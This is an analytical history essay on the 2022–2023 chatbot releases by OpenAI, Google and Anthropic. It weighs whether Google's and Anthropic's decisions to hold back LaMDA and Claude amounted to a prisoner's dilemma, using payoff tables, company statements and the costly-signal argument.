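# The ChatGPT launch and the end of restraint at Google and Anthropic, 2022–2023

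## What happened, and what would make it a prisoner's dilemma?

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022. Google had been demonstrating its own chatbot since 2021, and Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI staff founded in early 2021, had finished one some months before ChatGPT's launch. Both companies had kept theirs from general release, but by the end of March 2023 both had begun releasing chatbots.

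The episode is now a common example in arguments about competition between AI developers, where it is usually called a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared his decision to withhold the company's chatbot to a prisoner's dilemma, in an industry where the market rewards risk-taking and punishes responsible conduct. The comparison deserves some checking, because Amodei was involved in the events and it casts his company as the prisoner who kept silent.

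A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The chatbots discussed here are language models with further training in conversation, so that a person can type a question, read the reply and carry on from there. *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of its own conversational models, describes the goal as replies that make sense in context and are also specific, since "that's nice" is a sensible answer to almost anything. LaMDA and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 are both based on the Transformer, a design that Google's researchers had made freely available in 2017.

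The main events run as follows.

- 18 May 2021: Google unveils LaMDA at its developer conference.
- Spring or summer 2022: Anthropic finishes the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and keeps it for research.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Google's management reportedly declares a "code red".
- February 2023: Google announces a chatbot called Bard, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, announces a new Bing search engine with an OpenAI model inside it.
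- 14 March 2023: Anthropic offers Claude to customers beyond its first partners.
- Later in March 2023: Google opens Bard to the public.

The LaMDA and ChatGPT dates are firmer than the date for the early Claude. *LaMDA is the perfect example of how Google is cracking natural conversations* (Dogra, 2021) covered the LaMDA announcement on the day, and Willison (2023) gives 30 November for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the early Claude's training to the spring of 2022, whereas Perrigo has it just finishing in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. Counting back six months from 14 March 2023 gives mid-September, which fits Perrigo's date better than Anthropic's, though the accounts may be describing different stages of training.

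Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, relayed the code red story from The New York Times on 21 December. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not used the phrase himself, but according to Fortune (2023) he did not deny that the code red had happened. Retellings have since dropped this qualification. The headline of Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, attributes the declaration to Pichai. It is safest to treat "code red" as the reported name for an emergency response by Google's management.

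OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, describing it as a free research preview and saying that the underlying model had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). So by late summer, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had a capable language model, but none was yet offering the public the chatbot it would later become known for. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025).

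Here, holding means keeping a working chatbot from the general public, and releasing means offering it to them. In practice, the distinction was less clear. In *Understanding the world through language* (2022), Google promised to let small groups of people gradually try a second version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Anthropic announced Claude in *Introducing Claude* on 14 March 2023, after some months of closed testing with companies such as Notion and Quora, and invited readers to request access. Quora was already offering Claude to users of its own chat app. This was a release, but a narrower one than OpenAI's.

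### The game in one table

Game theory describes a situation by listing the players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome as a whole, including things other than money, such as winning or feeling guilty (both examples are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*). Amodei has said, in a podcast interview reported by NDTV, that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race. If so, that fear belongs in Anthropic's payoffs, because it makes releasing Claude worth less to Anthropic than the revenue alone would suggest. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) treats it as settled practice among game theorists that the modeller includes all the motives when drawing up the payoff table, and that nobody may add another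 afterwards to explain away a surprising move.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is better for a player whatever the other players do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, but all of them do worse if they all follow it than if none of them do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker then added the story of a prosecutor who questions two suspects in separate cells. The prosecutor's terms make confessing better for each suspect whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

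Put two chatbot developers in the cells, with invented numbers. Each entry gives firm A's payoff and then firm B's.

| | Firm B holds | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B holds, firm A gets 3 by holding and 5 by releasing, so it should release. If firm B releases, firm A gets 0 by holding and 1 by releasing, so it should still release. Releasing is dominant because it is better for firm A whatever firm B does. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for firm B. Both firms therefore release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding.

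Only the order of each firm's payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone (here, releasing while the other firm holds), R is the payoff when both cooperate, P is the payoff when both defect, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. Changing the 5 to 500 would leave the game the same. The condition also doesn't require comparing one firm's payoffs with the other's, so it can be applied to firms as different in size as Google and Anthropic, which had about fifty employees by Perrigo's figure.

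Calling something a prisoner's dilemma involves two claims, and people who use the phrase tend to argue for only one. Releasing has to be dominant (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), and both firms have to prefer mutual holding to mutual release (3 beats 1). If mutual release gave each firm 4, releasing would still be dominant, but there would be no dilemma, because both firms would prefer mutual release to mutual holding.

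If releasing is a firm's dominant strategy, the firm releases even when it is certain that its rival will hold. It doesn't need to predict the rival's choice or know what the rival wants. "We had to release because they did" therefore describes only the right-hand column, where the rival releases. Showing dominance also requires evidence for the left-hand column, that the firm would have released even if its rival had held.

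Two other games are similar. In a stag hunt, each firm's best outcome is for both to hold, so each does best by matching the other's choice. Cutting the payoff for releasing alone from 5 to 2 produces this game. In chicken, each firm's worst outcome is for both to release, so each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Cutting the payoff for mutual release from 1 to −1 produces this one. The online book *Social Dilemmas* gives an everyday example of chicken, in which a busy parent would prefer that someone else bring the food for a school party, but would bring all of it rather than see the party cancelled.

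The two firms may also have different payoffs. If releasing alone were worth 2 to firm B instead of 5, and firm A's payoffs stayed the same, B would prefer to hold as long as A held. But A's dominant strategy is still to release. B can work this out, so it releases too, because it would get 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Both firms end up with 1 when they could have had 3, as before, even though only A has a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because B has to know A's preferences and trust A to act on them.

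The table omits that more than two companies were involved, that they moved one after another and could see what the others had done, and that they expected to be launching products for years. Each of these differences can make cooperation easier than it is in the single simultaneous game. The table also omits partial release, such as a closed test with selected partners. If a firm has that third option, full release is dominant only if it is also better than partial release, whatever the rival does.

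### Withholding a model and not building one

People who argue about racing often conflate two kinds of restraint. Release restraint means keeping a finished model from the public while continuing to train and study models. Development restraint means not training a more capable model, or training it later. Google and Anthropic practised only release restraint.

At its 2021 conference, Google said it was looking forward to putting LaMDA's conversational features into its Assistant, Search and Workspace products, and a year later it announced a second, improved LaMDA. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that serious safety research requires large models, because some dangers and some remedies appear only at scale, and that a cautious laboratory would be of little use if it fell far behind the frontier. In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to commit to not developing models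 beyond a certain level of capability unless safety standards were met, but it had not made that commitment in 2022.

The distinction between withholding a chatbot and stopping work limits what the episode can be evidence for. A company that withholds a chatbot but keeps training can reverse itself in a few months, as both companies did, so withholding is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work would be. Stopping work would have different payoffs and need a separate payoff table. The two choices are still connected. According to Perrigo, Amodei held back Claude in the hope of slowing development elsewhere, because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger systems. ChatGPT then brought a rush of investment into the whole industry.

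### What nobody observed

By the end of March 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released chatbots, which puts them in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Whether releasing was the dominant strategy also depends on the payoffs in the other cells, above all on what Google or Anthropic stood to gain by releasing while everybody else held back.

Google's release of Bard doesn't show that releasing was its dominant strategy. Players in a game never get to choose among all of its outcomes, and an observer sees only the outcome they reach. Lehtinen makes this point against economists who take payoffs to be whatever choices reveal. We may be able to infer from Google's decision in March 2023 how it ranked holding and releasing once ChatGPT was out. But we can't infer how it would have ranked them if ChatGPT had not been released, and we need that ranking to fill in the left-hand column.

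Both firms release in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also both release in a stag hunt, once one stops trusting the other, or in the lopsided game where only one firm had a dominant strategy. A historian has more evidence than Lehtinen's observer, because the companies gave reasons for what they did and because Google and Anthropic behaved differently before ChatGPT appeared. But to show that release was a dominant strategy, a historian would need to know what Google would have done with Bard, and Anthropic with Claude, if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself. No archive records those decisions, because neither company had to make them.

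## Why did Google keep its LaMDA chatbots from the public?

Google was withholding chatbots almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2020 it described one called Meena, which Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had begun as a side project. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on public social media conversations.

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes how Google tested Meena. Crowdworkers chatted with Meena and several well-known chatbots, then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Each chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Meena scored 79%, and the average person scored 86%. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana,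 Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Meena scored 23 percentage points higher than the existing chatbots tested.

Google told the crowdworkers to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but the score did not measure accuracy separately or measure harm at all. Adiwardana and Luong said Google was not offering outsiders even a research demo because safety and bias were difficult problems, though it might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months.

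### What LaMDA could and could not do

The largest version of LaMDA, Meena's successor, had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. In its January 2022 LaMDA paper, Google added "interestingness" to the two older measures of quality and introduced two more measures.

- Safety is the share of replies that break none of a list of rules, for instance against violent content or slurs. The test used 1,458 turns of conversation from a set in which crowdworkers had raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke bad replies.
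- Groundedness covers only the replies that make claims about the outside world. It is the share of them that an authoritative source supports.

The paper has results for the 137-billion-parameter model both after pre-training, when it had only learned to predict text, and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples people have labelled or corrected.

| Measure | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
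|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safety | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The fine-tuned model generated several candidate replies and scored them itself. It dropped any whose safety score was too low and ranked the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness. It then checked the top-ranked reply with a search tool and rewrote it to fit the results. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it dropped the claim and mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

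Even so, about one reply in twenty on the safety test broke a rule, and more than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims lacked a good source. Crowdworkers who wrote their own replies using search tools did much better on both measures. These figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because the safety test was deliberately hostile and an unsupported claim can still be true. But some failures were plain. When a user asked about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin, LaMDA correctly answered that he had never landed on the moon, then said a few lines later that he had brought back moon rock.

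Google couldn't expect a bigger model to solve the safety problem either. Increasing the size of the pre-trained models from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised their safety score only from 84.8% to 88%. Fine-tuning helped more, but in a blog post accompanying the paper, Google called its work on the safety measure "very early". The paper presents LaMDA as a recipe that Google might eventually use to make versions fit for products.

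### What the public could try

When Google unveiled LaMDA in May 2021, it showed the audience two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane, but nobody outside the company could talk to it. Pichai told the audience that LaMDA was "still early research, so it doesn't get everything right", SiliconANGLE (2021) reported.

When Google announced its AI Test Kitchen app for LaMDA 2 a year later, Pichai warned from the stage that the demos might produce offensive text, according to 9to5Google. Registration opened in August 2022. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that the app would go first to small groups of Android users in the United States, then to iPhone users within weeks. In October, Google (2022) invited people in New Zealand to register too.

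People admitted to AI Test Kitchen could try three demos. "Imagine It" took the name of a place and offered ways to explore it in the imagination, "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks, and "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" held a conversation about dogs. Users could not ask LaMDA whatever came to mind, as anyone could with ChatGPT a few weeks later. This very small, partial release was much closer to withholding LaMDA than to releasing it.

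### The researchers who wanted to release it

Some of the people who built these chatbots thought Google was far too careful. The fullest account of the dispute is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The report relies heavily on unnamed sources, and the two central figures, De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer, declined to be interviewed.

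The Meena team wanted to release their chatbot at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 when it let researchers use a version of the model while at first keeping it from the public. Google's leadership refused, saying that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020. Pichai had published those principles in 2018 after staff protested against a military contract.

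Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to open it to outside researchers, to build it into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo. When the pair prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates.

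A Google spokesman told the Journal that the two researchers' work was interesting at the time, but that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. Both sides seem to have agreed about what happened, though not about whether it was wise, so the outline of the story is fairly reliable despite the unnamed sources. Pichai was prepared to lose these two important researchers, and to see them build a rival product, rather than commit Google to a launch.

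A second internal dispute made Google more cautious, though it is hard to tell by how much. In June 2022 an engineer named Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA might be sentient. After he published his conversations with LaMDA, Google dismissed him that summer for breaking its confidentiality policy, as Bove (2023) reported. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it when his views caused controversy inside the company. He is the only source for this account, which gives him a large role. Google had turned down requests to release Meena and LaMDA well before he spoke up, so his claim may have hardened the policy but didn't create it.

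### The staff meeting of December 2022

Google held an all-hands meeting in early December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. One of the most popular questions from employees was whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google, which had had LaMDA for some time. CNBC reported management's answers in an article that Newsio (2022) reposted.

Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that its mistakes would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust what Google tells them. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and of moving "more conservatively than a small startup", as the summary in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* confirms, though later accounts often credit both men with these famous phrases. Pichai said that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and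 that it had a lot planned for 2023.

Dean also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch. He told staff that such models make things up, for example that elephants lay the largest eggs. He thought factual errors mattered most in search-like products, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered in others. But he also said that Google had so far used language models out of sight and was "absolutely looking" to put them into prominent products.

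The comparison with a start-up has some merit. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could tell the public that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important, but Google could hardly say that about its own answers. But Dean and Pichai were also defending a decision that their own staff had begun to doubt, so they had good reason to present it as prudent.

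### Four motives

These accounts describe four motives, which are hard to separate because all four can apply to a single bad reply. If a Google chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, it would harm that person, embarrass the company, weaken the trust its search business depends on, and show that the product wasn't good enough.

**Doubt about the product** is the explanation with the best evidence. Pichai's remark about early research and the results in the LaMDA paper both date from before ChatGPT, when Google had no competitor's success to explain away. Companies presenting a new technology usually have reason to exaggerate how well it works, so Google's admissions deserve some weight. But Google's standard for release later changed. By March 2023, according to Fox Business, Google was saying that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement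 about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA's faults were real, but how much they mattered to Google depended on which competing products were available.

The evidence for **reputation** is nearly as good, though most of it is later. Dean said outright that it was a reason. Shazeer, who had left Google in frustration, gave much the same explanation in 2023, saying that large companies worry about launching "projects that can say anything" and weigh the risk against what they stand to gain. According to Business Insider (2023), he also said Google didn't believe a chatbot would become popular enough to justify the risk. Dean was defending the policy and Shazeer had left because of it, so their shared explanation is probably right. Google's staff also had the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

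There is fair evidence that Google was worried about **harm to users**. It cited safety and bias when it withheld Meena, and it collected 8,000 conversations to train LaMDA to be safer, which is more work than publicity alone would require. In December 2022, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). But outside critics doubted Google's sincerity from the start. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who says Google fired her in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models (Google denies firing her), called the LaMDA announcement "ethics washing". Her co-author Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, told The Verge that she had no confidence Google was being careful about the risks their paper described.

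The LaMDA paper described in some detail how to build such a chatbot. Google's decision to publish it may suggest that the company was more worried about what a chatbot would do under Google's name than about the effect of chatbots on people, whoever made them. The evidence is weak, since AI researchers at the time published almost as a matter of course, and anyone using the paper would still have had to train a model.

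**The threat to search advertising** is the motive with the least evidence. The Journal's sources said past controversies had made executives wary of what public demos could do to Google's reputation and to its search-advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. The executives may have feared that people would trust Google's search results less after seeing its chatbot talk nonsense, which is again a worry about reputation. Or they may have feared that people would ask the chatbot instead of the search engine and see fewer advertisements. Only the second fear would be a reason to withhold a good chatbot, and it is unclear from the Journal's sentence which one the executives had in mind.

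No Google executive has publicly given the second reason, protecting the search business. Their silence is only weak evidence against it, because Google had at least 90% of the search market by industry estimates and regulators were already examining the company, so an executive who held this view would have been foolish to announce it. There is also some other evidence against it. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said that the company had been showing search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. Google would not have been building a replacement for parts of its old search page if it simply wanted to protect that page, though it may have been in no hurry to launch one.

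### What Pichai and Brin have said since

Pichai discussed this again in October 2025, when Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, interviewed him at a conference. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported him saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". According to NDTV, he added that the product still had many problems in 2022 and hadn't reached a level that people would have accepted from Google.

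If "a different world" means one without ChatGPT, this is the most direct statement available about what Google would have done had OpenAI held back. It should be treated with caution, because after three years of questions about how OpenAI got there first, Google's chief executive had an incentive to say the company had been nearly ready. Google's statements in 2021 and 2022 confirm that it meant to put conversational models into its products eventually, but not that a general chatbot was only months away. In the autumn of 2022, it was still limiting access to a chatbot demo restricted to conversation about dogs.

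Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was harder on the company. At a Stanford University event in December 2025, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said Google "for sure messed up" and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that Google had underinvested and had not taken the technology seriously enough when it published the Transformer paper about eight years earlier. This second complaint describes inattention to development, not deliberate restraint.

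Brin and Pichai describe the same fault in the product but disagree about whether it justified waiting. Brin knows that millions of people forgave ChatGPT for saying dumb things. Google's executives did not know this would happen when they turned down De Freitas and Shazeer, so his verdict shows that the decision turned out badly but is weak evidence about whether it was reasonable at the time. His account of the motive is better evidence, because it is unflattering and agrees with what Dean and Shazeer had said earlier.

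### Did Google's restraint depend on its rivals?

Google's conduct before ChatGPT doesn't fit a stag hunt well, since in a stag hunt it would have held back only while it expected others to. It refused to give outsiders even limited access to Meena after OpenAI had given them access to GPT-2. In August 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened up its own chatbot, and Google began taking names for AI Test Kitchen the same month, as The Verge's *Google has opened up the waitlist to talk to its experimental AI* noted. Two months later Google was still offering the same three demos to people who registered. Google may have been watching only for a rival large or popular enough to hurt it, and Meta's chatbot may not have qualified. But nobody at Google seems to have described such a policy, then or since.

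There is no sign that Google was trying to prevent a race either. Dean, Manyika, Pichai and Brin all explained its caution by what a bad chatbot could do to users or to Google. None of them mentioned an understanding with other developers, or a hope that others would slow down if Google did. Google also published the Transformer and its method for building LaMDA, which a company hoping for a slowdown would have had good reason to keep secret.

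Google seems to have had its own reasons for holding back, which applied whether or not other companies did the same. It stopped holding back soon after ChatGPT launched, perhaps partly because OpenAI had changed what the public would put up with. Pichai said in 2025 that the launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". If he remembers correctly, ChatGPT both threatened to take Google's users and made an imperfect chatbot less embarrassing to release.

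## What did Anthropic withhold, and why?

Anthropic says it was cautious mainly because of how a good chatbot might affect other companies, while Google's executives said they worried that a bad one might harm users or Google. Anthropic's explanation is a large part of why people cite the episode as an example of restraint, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic and dates from after ChatGPT's launch.

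### The first Claude

Anthropic dates the first Claude to spring 2022, Perrigo to that summer, and other accounts to early 2022 or March. All of them may be right, because a chatbot has no single date of completion. Developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it for conversation, try it out among themselves and fine-tune it again, so Anthropic could have had a usable Claude in March and a much better one in August. This fits Perrigo's description of a team in awe of a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, which would be a strange reaction to a model the staff had been using since the spring. But Perrigo was writing two years later, mainly about Amodei's decision, and may have placed the training closer to that decision than it was.

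Amodei has since called the withheld model "an early version of Claude, Claude 1", NDTV reported. The model Anthropic released in March 2023 is also called Claude 1, so the public probably received a later version than the one Anthropic first withheld. None of these accounts describes how the two differed.

The date Anthropic finished its chatbot determines how long the company held it back before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That period was eight months if the chatbot was finished at the end of March, but only three if it was finished in late August. By Amodei's count, the delay lasted six months, roughly two and a half before ChatGPT's launch and three and a half after it, so more than half of it came when Anthropic could no longer be the first to launch.

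Claude was a withheld model by the definition used here, but it was not secret, and a few people outside Anthropic could use it during this time. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, recalled in 2025 that there had been a "friends and family" version in the workplace chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company also gave access from 2022, before Claude was on sale, to selected researchers interested in safety and in AI's effects on society. Anthropic chose its testers, whereas Google's AI Test Kitchen accepted registrations from the public.

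### The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic first explained the decision in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. The explanation is two sentences long, in a passage about capabilities research, work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic said it mostly did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful even about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do. It gave Claude as an example, saying the company had decided "to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments".

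The surrounding passage suggests that Anthropic feared what other developers would do once they had seen Claude. But in the sentence itself, Anthropic only ranked two uses of a model, and a small start-up might well put research ahead of a product without thinking about its rivals. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not connect that warning to Claude.

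Amodei told Perrigo in a 2024 interview that fear of a race led him to keep Claude inside the company for more safety testing. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." His uncertainty makes the account a little easier to believe, since someone inventing a noble motive for the company would probably have sounded more certain.

Amodei gave the fullest and most recent explanation in February 2026, on Nikhil Kamath's podcast *WTF Is*. Besides the fear of an arms race, he cited the fear of having too little time to build such systems safely. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, according to NDTV. In exchange, he said, "probably the world gained a few months". He called the situation a "one-time overhang", by which he seems to have meant that Anthropic briefly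 had a model well ahead of anything the public had used. He added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were.

These three statements don't contradict one another, and a long interview naturally contains more detail than two sentences in a company post. But the stated motive has become clearer and more generous with time. In the 2023 account, Anthropic preferred research to deployment. In the 2024 account, it wanted to avoid a race, and in the 2026 account, it gave up the consumer market to do so. The last account was given with knowledge of ChatGPT's success. Perrigo's estimate that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars depends on the same hindsight, because it assumes that Claude would have been received as ChatGPT was. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but nobody has published a forecast from 2022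 showing how much he expected to lose.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave an account that offers some outside support for the race motive. He talked with Amodei about Anthropic's plans in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT, and later described the conversation. As he understood it, Anthropic would spend heavily on training and build models at least as good as the best in existence, so that it could study their safety, but it would offer outsiders only its second-best models. When another company released a model better than those already public, Anthropic would catch up. The plan was meant to keep Anthropic from either feeding a race or becoming irrelevant.

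Branwen recalled the conversation more than a year later, when he knew how Claude's release had gone. But he did not work for Anthropic, and the plan he described is more specific than anything the company had published. If his memory is accurate, Amodei was already thinking in 2022 about how Anthropic's releases would affect other developers.

Branwen spoke up because of a dispute about a later model, Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Perrigo noted that it was by some measures the most capable system then available to the public. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest funders, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not significantly advancing the frontier with a launch. Critics concluded that the company had broken a promise.

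Some Anthropic employees defended the company by saying it had never made an explicit commitment, only described its priorities at the time. One person with long experience of AI safety circles had never heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3 came out, although another said that an Anthropic employee remembered it as common knowledge in 2022. Other defenders pointed out that Claude 3 beat GPT-4, by then a year old, by only small margins on most tests. Anthropic itself did not make this argument. When asked, it said that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond it.

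Anthropic's published statements favour the company, since *Core views on AI safety* contains no promise to stay behind anyone. Anthropic wrote there that it had to make every effort not to accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that it could not let its safety research fall far behind the frontier. A company could keep to both and still sometimes lead. Most likely, Anthropic did intend in 2022 to let others go first but never publicly committed to this, and some listeners took the intention for a promise. Amodei's critics reply that someone raising large sums for a dangerous technology shouldn't leave an important investor with the wrong idea, which is a fair criticism even if the misunderstanding was innocent.

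There was also a good argument for abandoning the plan. If a company feels free to release whatever its competitors have already released, the most careless competitor sets the standard for everyone. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023 instead ties a model's release to the harm it could do and the safeguards in place. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic left people to discover the change from a product launch.

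### Why Anthropic released Claude in March 2023

Anthropic first explained the release by writing that it had begun deploying Claude "now that the gap between it and the public state of the ...". The natural reading of "smaller" is that Anthropic still thought Claude somewhat better than anything the public could use, though retellings tend to say that others had caught up. Some readers noticed the remaining gap at once and asked why a company worried about racing would release a model that was still ahead. The likely answer is that ChatGPT had already shown everyone most of what Claude could do, so releasing Claude would add less to the pressure on other developers than it would have the summer before. Any remaining lead did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the same day that Anthropic opened Claude to more customers.

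In 2026 Amodei gave a simpler reason, which did not depend on the size of the gap. He said that once another company had released its chatbot, the reaction at Anthropic was that "the arms race has kicked off", and "now we can release our model". Anthropic had been trying to prevent a race, and once one had begun, waiting no longer served that purpose.

Both reasons justify a release in March 2023, but they imply different conduct afterwards. A company that cares about the gap should hold back again whenever it is well ahead of what the public can use, while one that held back only to prevent the race has no reason to do so once the race has started. Anthropic released Claude 3 while regarding it as ahead of every public model. That decision and Amodei's description of the overhang as a one-time event both fit the second reason better.

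Sceptics have suggested that the real reason was money, which is absent from both explanations. Perrigo reported that Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic through his cryptocurrency firm FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps Anthropic could withhold Claude on principle while it had a rich and sympathetic backer, and put it on sale when it had to find new backers.

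This theory can't explain the original decision, which Amodei made while FTX still looked sound. Anthropic also kept FTX's $500 million after the bankruptcy, and other investors bought most of FTX's stake in 2024. But Anthropic could no longer expect more money from FTX, and training was becoming very expensive. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3 between $30 million and $300 million, and expected leading models to cost about $1 billion each by the end of 2024. Raising such sums is easier with a product to show investors. ChatGPT launched in the same month that FTX collapsed, so we can't separate the two influences by looking at when Claude was released. The need for money probably made the release more urgent, though Anthropic doesn't mention it in its accounts of what happened.

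### Did the delay work as a signal?

The best-known argument for the delay appeared in October 2023 in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so she had no obvious interest in flattering Anthropic. *Decoding Intentions* argued that by waiting until another company had launched a similarly capable product, Anthropic was showing that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The Decoder, which quoted the passage, reported that the brief's criticism of OpenAI led to a confrontation between Toner and Altman.

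The argument relies on a costly signal, an act that shows intent because it would be expensive for someone without that intent. Suppose that delaying a launch costs a company 10 in lost income. A company that sincerely wants to prevent a race values the delay at 12, so it waits. A company that cares only about money waits only if the good reputation it earns is worth more than 10. If the reputation is worth 4, only the sincere company waits, so observers can tell that a company that waits is sincere. If the reputation is worth 11, both companies wait, and observers can't tell which one is sincere.

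CSET distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly.

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future instead of the present, such as the continuing expense of letting others verify what an AI system does.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time.

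Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the Claude delay as an installment cost, which they described as a fixed cost that cannot be offset over time. Each month without a launch, Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it would not get back. They thought Anthropic was trying to encourage better industry norms, not hoping to recover the loss later through a larger market share.

The loss may have been recoverable. Many people in AI safety circles saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money and acclaim, and Perrigo found in 2024 that this reputation had mostly lasted. Such a reputation helps a company recruit researchers who might otherwise refuse to work on advanced AI. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, Anthropic could have recovered part of the loss, and a shrewd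 company with no interest in preventing a race might have delayed too. That makes the delay weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, though it doesn't show that the company was insincere.

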